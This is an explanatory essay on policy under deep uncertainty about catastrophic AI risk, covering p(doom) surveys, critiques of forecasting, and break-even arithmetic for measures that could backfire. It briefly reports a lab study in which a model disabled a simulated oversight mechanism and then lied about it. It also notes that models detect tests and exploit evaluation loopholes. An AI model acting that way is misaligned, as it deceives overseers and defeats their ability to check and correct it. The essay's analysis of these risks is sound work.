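# Policy under deep uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk: inaction, drastic action and measures that backfire

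## What is uncertain, and what can policy do about it?

Companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, assist research and act for long periods without supervision. Some researchers think that more advanced versions could end human life or leave humans without control over their future. Others find the idea implausible. Governments have to choose a policy while experts disagree, and doing nothing is one of the choices. This is a problem of decision-making under deep uncertainty, a field whose methods analysts developed for questions such as climate change, where officials must act on disputed forecasts.

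In this debate, a catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a comparable scale. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, and serious estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty.

### The dangers, and the limits of past data

Loss of control is the oldest of these fears, and computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition is broader than catastrophe because it includes disasters from which people recover. The report names three conditions for loss of control: a system must have capabilities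 that can undermine control, such as hiding its actions from monitors; it must have a propensity to use them that way; and someone must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm.

Misuse requires only a person with bad intentions, not any such propensity. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 scientists and experts also warn that advanced AI may let novices do harm in fields from cybersecurity to biotechnology. States might also go to war over a technology that seems to promise a decisive advantage, or hand military decisions to systems that escalate conflicts faster than officials can intervene.

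No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about the odds. Suppose that every year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 carried the same chance *q* of catastrophe. The chance of getting through four years without one is (1 − *q*)⁴, which stays above 5% for any *q* up to about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual risks higher than that, and are consistent with a risk of zero.

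The assumption of a constant chance is wrong in any case, because the systems keep changing. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. One reason was that AI agents, which plan and act with little oversight, lost track of long tasks. Agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour would grow to between one and a half and four hours in a year, and by late 2026 the strongest agents often finished software jobs of a day or more. The judgement may have been right about the systems of 2025 but wrong about later ones.

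Tests before release could in principle make up for the missing accident record, but they have become harder to rely on because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it would be true whether the probability of such harm were 1% or 50%.

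### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under *risk*, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A fire insurer cannot say which house will burn, but knows roughly what share of similar houses will. Under *uncertainty*, the case is too unlike any other for anyone to form such a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has to rely on an estimate because there aren't enough comparable decisions to work out a distribution.

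AI policy involves both risk and uncertainty. How often a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a medicine is a matter of risk, because a tester can ask it ten thousand questions and count the errors. But policymakers face uncertainty about whether the first AI system able to outwit its overseers would do so, since there will be only one first system.

Knight thought that people facing a single uncertain decision still turn their opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other odds. But he insisted that they make two judgements, the estimate itself and their confidence in it, and that their actions depend as much on their confidence as on the estimate. Two people may both give a p(doom) of 10%, one after years of study and the other on a hunch, and have good reason to act differently.

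Businesses manage uncertainty partly by pooling it across many decisions, since errors in separate judgements tend to cancel out. A sensible person therefore rarely treats a decision in isolation. Knight allowed an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. Human extinction is the extreme case, because there would be no other ventures to make up the loss.

Deep uncertainty covers more than unknown probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the models that describe how the system works, the probabilities, and the value of the possible outcomes. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science body, used both "Knightian" and "deep" uncertainty to mean that the possible outcomes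 are known but their probabilities are imprecise. The broader RAND definition suits AI better, because people dispute all three.

The first uncertainty is about how AI will develop. In one laboratory study, an AI model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when researchers confronted it, made false statements about what it had done. One interpretation is that this is an early form of behaviour that will become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. Another is that the extreme instruction caused the behaviour, and that monitoring will catch anything worse. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether, or how, such behaviour would scale up to loss of control.

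People dispute the probabilities even when they share a model. Two analysts may agree that a novice who wants a biological weapon needs instructions, which AI might supply, and then materials, equipment and practical skill, which it cannot simply hand over, but disagree about how many people the later steps would stop. If 1,000 people tried and the practical barriers let through one in 100, about ten would succeed, but if they let through one in 100,000, the expected number would be 0.01. These figures are invented, but the same review finds it difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back.

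People who agreed on every fact would still disagree about policy because their values differ. Suppose a rule delays advanced AI by ten years and lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and everyone accepts both figures. A patient who might have lived to see an AI-designed treatment would lose a great deal, while the people who gain most may not be born for centuries. Climate economists have a well-known dispute of this kind. Cai (2025) recounts in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a discount factor of 0.999, where a standard climate-economy model used 0.985. Applied annually, the first factor makes welfare a century from now count for about 90% of welfare today, and the second for about 22%. Better measurements of the climate or of AI would not settle either dispute.

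### The default outcome and the expected response

Unlike an eclipse, the events in a long-range forecast depend partly on what people do in the meantime. Lempert and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of long-term policy. Knight had already described deliberate action as requiring a "twofold inference", first about what would happen without interference and then about what difference the action would make.

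The first inference gives the *default outcome*, meaning what people expect to happen if governments adopt no new policy. A probability of catastrophe on that assumption is a conditional probability. An all-things-considered probability drops the assumption and includes the response that the speaker expects. In the simplest case, with one possible response, the two are related as follows:

P = (1 − *r*) × *p*₀ + *r* × *p*₁

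In this formula, *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe with no new policy, *p*₁ is the probability if governments respond, and *r* is the chance that they do.

Suppose Ana believes that the chance of catastrophe is 40% without a good response from governments and 5% with one, and that governments have a 70% chance of responding well. Ana's overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. Ana could honestly give either 40% or 15.5% as a p(doom). A colleague with identical beliefs might choose the other figure, and the two would seem to disagree.

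People can also quote similar numbers while disagreeing about policy. Suppose Ben thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% whatever policy is adopted, and Ana quotes 15.5%. They seem to agree, but Ana thinks the chance is 35 percentage points lower with a good response than without one. For a minister considering a bill, their disagreement over whether policy can reduce the risk is the one that matters.

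An all-things-considered figure can also mislead the officials whose response it predicts. If they read Ana's 15.5% as a reason to relax, and the chance of a response falls to 20%, the probability of catastrophe rises to 33%. A response can also increase the risk. If Ana had expected the measure to raise the chance of catastrophe to 50%, the same 70% chance of a response would give an overall probability of 47%, which is above the default.

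Published estimates of AI risk seldom include all the details needed to compare them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at one in ten. This gives the period, but to compare it with another person's figure, a reader would also need to know whether both figures cover the same events and what response each person assumed. Ord himself cautions, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that such numbers are there to show "the right order of magnitude".

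### The range of choices

The options open to governments differ widely in cost and coercion. In rough order, they are:

- Inaction leaves AI development to existing law and market incentives, whether by decision or by delay.
- Reporting rules oblige developers to tell the authorities about dangerous events, as California's Senate Bill 53 does for a class of "critical safety incidents" that includes loss of control.
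- Testing requirements have someone examine systems for dangerous capabilities, and a US Senate bill from 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes.
- Pacing slows the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.
- A pause halts the training of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a set time or until developers meet some condition.
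- A ban forbids such training with no date for its return.
- Enforcement by force backs a pause or a ban with coercion against those who refuse, at the extreme by military attack on another country's data centres.

A ban and enforcement by force are drastic measures, meaning policies that involve very large costs or coercion. Developers have already adopted some of the milder options voluntarily. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that leading developers' safety policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment when the required safeguards are missing.

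### Two ways to go wrong

One error is to do too little, so that a catastrophe happens that an available measure would have prevented. The other is to do harm by doing too much. This includes measures whose harms far outweigh their benefits and measures that *backfire*, meaning they raise the risk they were meant to lower. These two failings need separate treatment. A pause that gave up valuable medical research but made catastrophe less likely would do harm without backfiring, whereas a pause that stopped careful developers while careless ones continued might backfire.

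Both errors are familiar from other fields. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observe that when there is too much uncertainty for methods such as cost-benefit analysis to work, decision-makers often fail to act, or act in ways that damage their long-run prospects. Mengesha traces similar failures to the habit of settling on a forecast before acting. Either the parties cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they agree on one and plan around it, and the plan fails when events turn out differently.

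Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. The United Nations panel uses the same phrase and stresses the second risk, that the evidence may arrive too late to use. Neither group recommends a particular policy, and the dilemma is not itself a reason to prefer one. Waiting does little harm if there is clear warning of danger and a response takes effect quickly, but great harm otherwise.

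How drastic a policy is does not determine whether it will do too little or backfire. A ban could be drastic and still do too little if it covered only a few countries. A mild measure can backfire. Suppose a law requires a test before release, and an AI system behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested. A hospital or a power company may then rely on the certificate and give the system access it would otherwise have refused.

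## How far apart are the estimates, and can they guide policy?

Whether early action on AI looks prudent or wasteful depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so several groups have asked researchers and forecasters to estimate that probability, often called p(doom). The answers differ so widely that some critics, including both people who doubt the danger and people who expect disaster, consider p(doom) a poor guide to policy.

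### The main surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who described the results with the institute, reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about near-term events, made forecasts between June and October. The 169 participants had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) quote the organisers' conclusion that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

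In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 1,321 of them answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Kauk (2026) reanalysed their answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Two newer surveys date from 2026. In February, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panellists gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at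 mental and physical tasks.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | 5% | Kauk |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders* |
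| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

These figures describe different events, and the summit's organisers did not specify that AI had to be the cause. For the death of a tenth of humanity, Hadshar gives medians of 12% for the 2022 experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, four to six times their figures for extinction.

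Some experts use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The examples of catastrophic outcomes were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

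### Disagreement within the groups

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The middle 90% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers from 0% to 70%. One commenter on the safety leaders' survey reanalyzed the tournament data, leaving out seven people who had answered exactly zero. Among the remaining experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile was still below one in a million, and the 95th was 37%.

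Well-known individuals are just as divided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of 0% from Yann LeCun and about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent figures from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his figure does not account for the chance that either happens.

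The wording of a question can change estimates by several orders of magnitude. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes an experiment that the tournament's organisers ran with members of the public. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" chance. The median was 600,000 times lower, at 1 in 30 million. People may treat 1% as the smallest natural percentage, and the lightning example may have lowered their answers. Either way, many respondents had no settled belief about the risk.

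The estimates also depend on who answers. The organisers of the February poll acknowledge that people who think AI is harmless seldom attend a summit on existential risk. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers could be biased in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people enter the field because they believe AI will change the world, and that this belief makes them readier to imagine it ending the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics have also faulted the 2023 survey because the people who replied may differ from those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher responds that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

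An official who asked several chatbots instead would get similar answers. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist.

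### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Induction relies on a reference class, a group of similar past cases such as the houses in Knight's fire-insurance example. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

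Deduction relies on a trusted theory. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Physicists can estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global disaster. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

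That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) and a fairly relaxed superforecaster (at the 25th) differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no special models or evidence behind it.

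A good track record could still make a guess worth trusting, but only if the record comes from a similar enough subject. People would not believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. A track record is also weak statistical evidence that someone judges rare dangers well, because forecasters could habitually exaggerate those dangers and still have an excellent record.

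Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show this.

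Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happened. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The two differ only on events whose true probability *p* is below ε, and on such an event F's expected advantage is:

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

F's advantage averages about ε/4, or 0.0025, over values of *p* from 0 to ε. One event in 100 falls in that range, so F's average advantage across all forecasts is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

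A difference this small is easily lost in chance variation. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). After a million forecasts, the standard error is about 0.0003, more than ten times F's advantage. It takes some hundred million forecasts to reduce the error to about the size of the advantage, and several times more to confirm the advantage with confidence. Under the Brier score, which measures squared error, the number needed is around a trillion.

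These totals depend heavily on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would separate them with 95% confidence. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Gross exaggeration could be detected with even fewer. If G gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But they are right that skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI, and nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

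In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts had done worse in earlier research. The later comparison gives no reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% more than the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

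### Legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument would matter even if forecasters were more skilful. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who would lose from the restriction are entitled to an explanation, which an official cannot give by citing only a forecaster's intuition.

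This is a good objection to a law that rests on a number alone. It is weaker against a law that rests on reasons people can inspect, such as test results showing that a model helps novices make weapons. People who live with a danger that a company creates may also be owed an explanation, since they have not consented to the danger and could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but someone who regards building a dangerous system as an imposition on others would place it on the developer.

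### In defence of rough numbers

A policy decision assumes a probability even when no one states it. A minister who rejects a costly safety rule because the danger is "negligible" is acting as though the probability were too low to justify the rule. Stating the figure would let others challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to stating one. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a ceiling of about 0.015%. They used the episode to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But people also interpret words such as "unlikely" differently, and a number at least makes the difference visible.

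Uncertainty also counts against confident claims that restrictions are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In principle they could, just as a person can know that removing a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous without knowing how likely a fire is. But they would need to explain how restrictions make AI more dangerous, and they left that to a later essay. The unreliability of forecasts does not establish whether restrictions would help or harm.

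Giving numbers can also turn a dispute about extinction into one that people can check sooner. Suppose Carla gives a p(doom) of 2%, but says it would rise to 30% if an AI system escaped its developer's control and survived for a month. To be consistent, Carla must put the chance of such an escape at no more than 2/30, or about 7%, because a higher chance would by itself push p(doom) above 2%. If a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance of such an escape within three years, the two disagree about something that events may settle. They might never have noticed this if both had only called catastrophe "unlikely".

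Yudkowsky expects disaster, but he wants people to stop trading p(doom) figures. According to Lawfare, his pessimism has stayed stable since 2022, though AI has changed greatly. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that a useful figure would depend on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have "wildly different models". He adds that most people aren't trained to give such a number meaningfully, and that people now use it as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

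Several people pointed out in reply that this question has problems too, because policies usually lower a risk without eliminating it and the answer depends on which government acts. One said it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but found it more useful to estimate the chance under particular policies. Estimates of that kind answer much of Yudkowsky's first objection.

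### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median estimate among researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Among the safety leaders, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The mean rises this far above the median when a minority gives very high estimates, because low estimates cannot go below zero to balance them.

The same thing happens inside one person's head. Suppose Dev is unsure which of three accounts of advanced AI is right:

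- Dev gives a 40% chance to the view that AI will remain a tool people can switch off, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 0.01%.
- Dev gives a 45% chance to the view that AI will be dangerous but that early accidents will prompt a strong response, in which case the probability is 1%.
- Dev gives a 15% chance to the view that AI will resist control and succeed, in which case the probability is 60%.

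The mean is 0.40 × 0.01% + 0.45 × 1% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 9.5%. The median is 1%. About 95% of the mean comes from an account that Dev thinks is probably wrong.

For Dev, the correct probability of catastrophe is 9.5%, because the rules of probability require weighting each account by its chance of being true. People who worry about AI infer that someone can have a substantial p(doom) without finding the alarming account convincing, as long as they are not confident that it is false. Sceptics reply that the 9.5% is little more than a restatement of the 15% weight on the alarming account, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it. If Dev cut that weight to 5% and moved the difference to the middle account, the mean would drop to about 3.6% and the median would stay at 1%.

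Ignorance alone can also produce a high mean. Someone who knows very little might think the true probability is equally likely to lie in any tenfold band between one in a million and one. Their median would be one in a thousand, but their mean would be about 7%. A sceptic would call the 7% an artefact, since the same reasoning would make almost any danger that is hard to rule out look serious. The best answer is that this person should look for reasons to discount the high bands, and that if there are none, the danger does deserve attention. Both sides have reason to seek evidence about which account is true, because it would change the mean far more than refining the middle estimates would.

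No rule of probability requires giving 1,321 researchers equal weight when averaging their estimates, or letting one answer of 100% given on a hunch raise the mean as much as 20 answers of 5% given after long study. If a government quotes the mean, the most alarmed respondents determine much of the figure. The median would be the same whether they had answered 20% or 100%.

### Do higher estimates go with stricter policies?

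*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. It asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The options ranged from never to as fast as possible. Answers correlated strongly with views on how serious the risk is. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8.

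Field found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This fits an earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, a person's p(doom) and policy preferences may both follow from a general outlook, and changing their p(doom) might not change their preferences.

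Field also suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being shut down. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Many experts did not belong fully to either camp. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

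People can also agree on the risk and want opposite policies. Dario Amodei has predicted a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", yet Anthropic, the company he runs, builds some of the most advanced AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the same figure in support of a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks that rivals will build such systems anyway, or that the systems will bring enormous benefits, can accept the estimate and reject the treaty.

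Support for a halt also depends on values, so even someone with a very high estimate of p(doom) may not favour one. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, one respondent would find developing AGI unacceptable only if p(doom) reached 80%. The respondent argued that even an AI that had taken power might solve problems such as poverty and ageing, and that a pause might become permanent.

Public opinion is harder to interpret, because pollsters have often asked about priorities rather than particular policies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Someone who agrees might want only more safety research, or might want a ban. The public also doesn't consistently expect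 more harm than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

Warnings have had mixed effects on opinion. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached that stage of the study. Kestin and Soares got a clearer result when they surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate. None of the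 ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

The Harvard study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors, Nate Soares, gave the talk. The audience had chosen to come, and 93% already agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority, so few people remained for the talk to persuade on that point. Attendees answered straight after the event, and none of the questions covered a specific policy, so the results cannot show whether the higher estimates lasted or led anyone to support stricter rules.

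## How does a probability of catastrophe turn into a choice of policy?

To decide for or against a particular law, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% must also judge how often the law would prevent a catastrophe and how often it would cause one. The arithmetic below combines these judgements using invented figures, and leaves out costs at first.

### A break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if governments adopt no new policy. Of the cases that would end in catastrophe, a measure saves a share *s*. Of the cases that would have turned out safely, it ruins a share *h*. The measure therefore changes the probability of catastrophe by:

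−*sp* + *h*(1 − *p*)

It lowers the risk only if *sp* is larger than *h*(1 − *p*), which happens when:

*p* > *h* / (*s* + *h*)

The fraction on the right is the measure's *break-even probability*. If *p* is lower than that, the measure backfires.

Suppose a moderate measure, such as compulsory testing and slower development, saves 20% of the doomed cases and ruins 1% of the safe ones. Its break-even probability is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. Suppose a drastic measure, such as a ban backed by military force, saves 60% of the doomed cases but ruins 30% of the safe ones, perhaps because it drives development into secret projects with few safeguards. Its break-even probability is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

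For example, if *p* is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures would end in catastrophe by default. The moderate measure prevents catastrophe in 20 of those but causes it in 9 of the other 900, which leaves 89 catastrophes. The drastic measure prevents 60 catastrophes but causes 270, which leaves 310.

| Risk with no new policy | Risk with the moderate measure | Risk with the drastic measure |
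|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 30.1% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 31% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 32% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 34% |
| 60% | 48.4% | 36% |
| 90% | 72.1% | 39% |

Compared with the moderate measure, the drastic one saves an extra 40% of the doomed cases and ruins an extra 29% of the safe ones. It is the better choice only when 0.4*p* is larger than 0.29(1 − *p*), which means a *p* above about 42%. Between 33% and 42%, the drastic measure is better than nothing, but the moderate one is better still. On these figures, inaction is best when *p* is low, moderate steps when it is middling and drastic steps when it is high.

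The rule works only with the default probability. Someone whose default probability is 60%, but who instead used their all-things-considered probability of 20%, would choose the moderate measure even though their beliefs support the drastic one.

### How well do people know *s* and *h*?

Nobody has measured *s* or *h* for any serious proposal, and they matter as much as *p*. Equivalently to the rule above, the odds of catastrophe, *p*/(1 − *p*), must exceed *h*/*s*. Overestimating *h* tenfold therefore has the same effect on the decision as underestimating the odds tenfold.

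Suppose Elena and Farid both put *p* at 20% and agree that the drastic measure would save 60% of the doomed cases. Elena thinks it would ruin 10% of the safe ones, so she expects it to cut the risk to 16%. Farid thinks it would ruin 30%, so he expects it to raise the risk to 32%.

Much of the uncertainty about *s* comes from safety research, because slowing AI down helps mainly if researchers use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The main scenario takes its estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a worked example, the group gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed for 18 months.

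A regulator in this scenario promises to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without protection, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, which adds up to about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive, no policy could keep both promises.

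In Gan's model, if productivity is somewhat above the minimum, one policy cuts the risk from 75% to 8% and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13%. If the policy ruined no safe cases, *s* would be about 89%. But Gan models the rival only as a deadline, so these figures leave out most of the ways slowing down could backfire.

The model does include one of them. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful AI model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which comes with each advance. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing AI models and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. It lowers the total danger only if safety research more than offsets the added exposure.

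Delay can also leave people exposed to dangers unrelated to AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a safe superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases. Delaying it would then tend to lower the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to raise it otherwise. If the other dangers carried a 0.1% risk each year, a ten-year delay would expose people to about a 1% risk that a safe AI might have removed. This risk alone would account for the moderate measure's *h* of 1%.

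### Adding costs and lost benefits

A measure can lower the risk and still cost too much. Let *c* be its cost as a fraction of the loss that a catastrophe would cause. The measure is then worth adopting when:

*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*s* + *h*)

If the moderate measure had other drawbacks as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 9.5%. Someone with a *p* of 7% would agree that the measure reduces the risk of catastrophe but reject it because those drawbacks outweigh the reduction.

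The hard part is estimating *c*. For a ban, *c* is mostly the loss of the growth and medical progress that AI would have brought. Estimating it means weighing that loss against human survival, which several economists have tried to do.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

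δ × *v* < *g*

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers usually value a year of life at around $250,000, or about six times average consumption, so *v* starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money is less useful to them.

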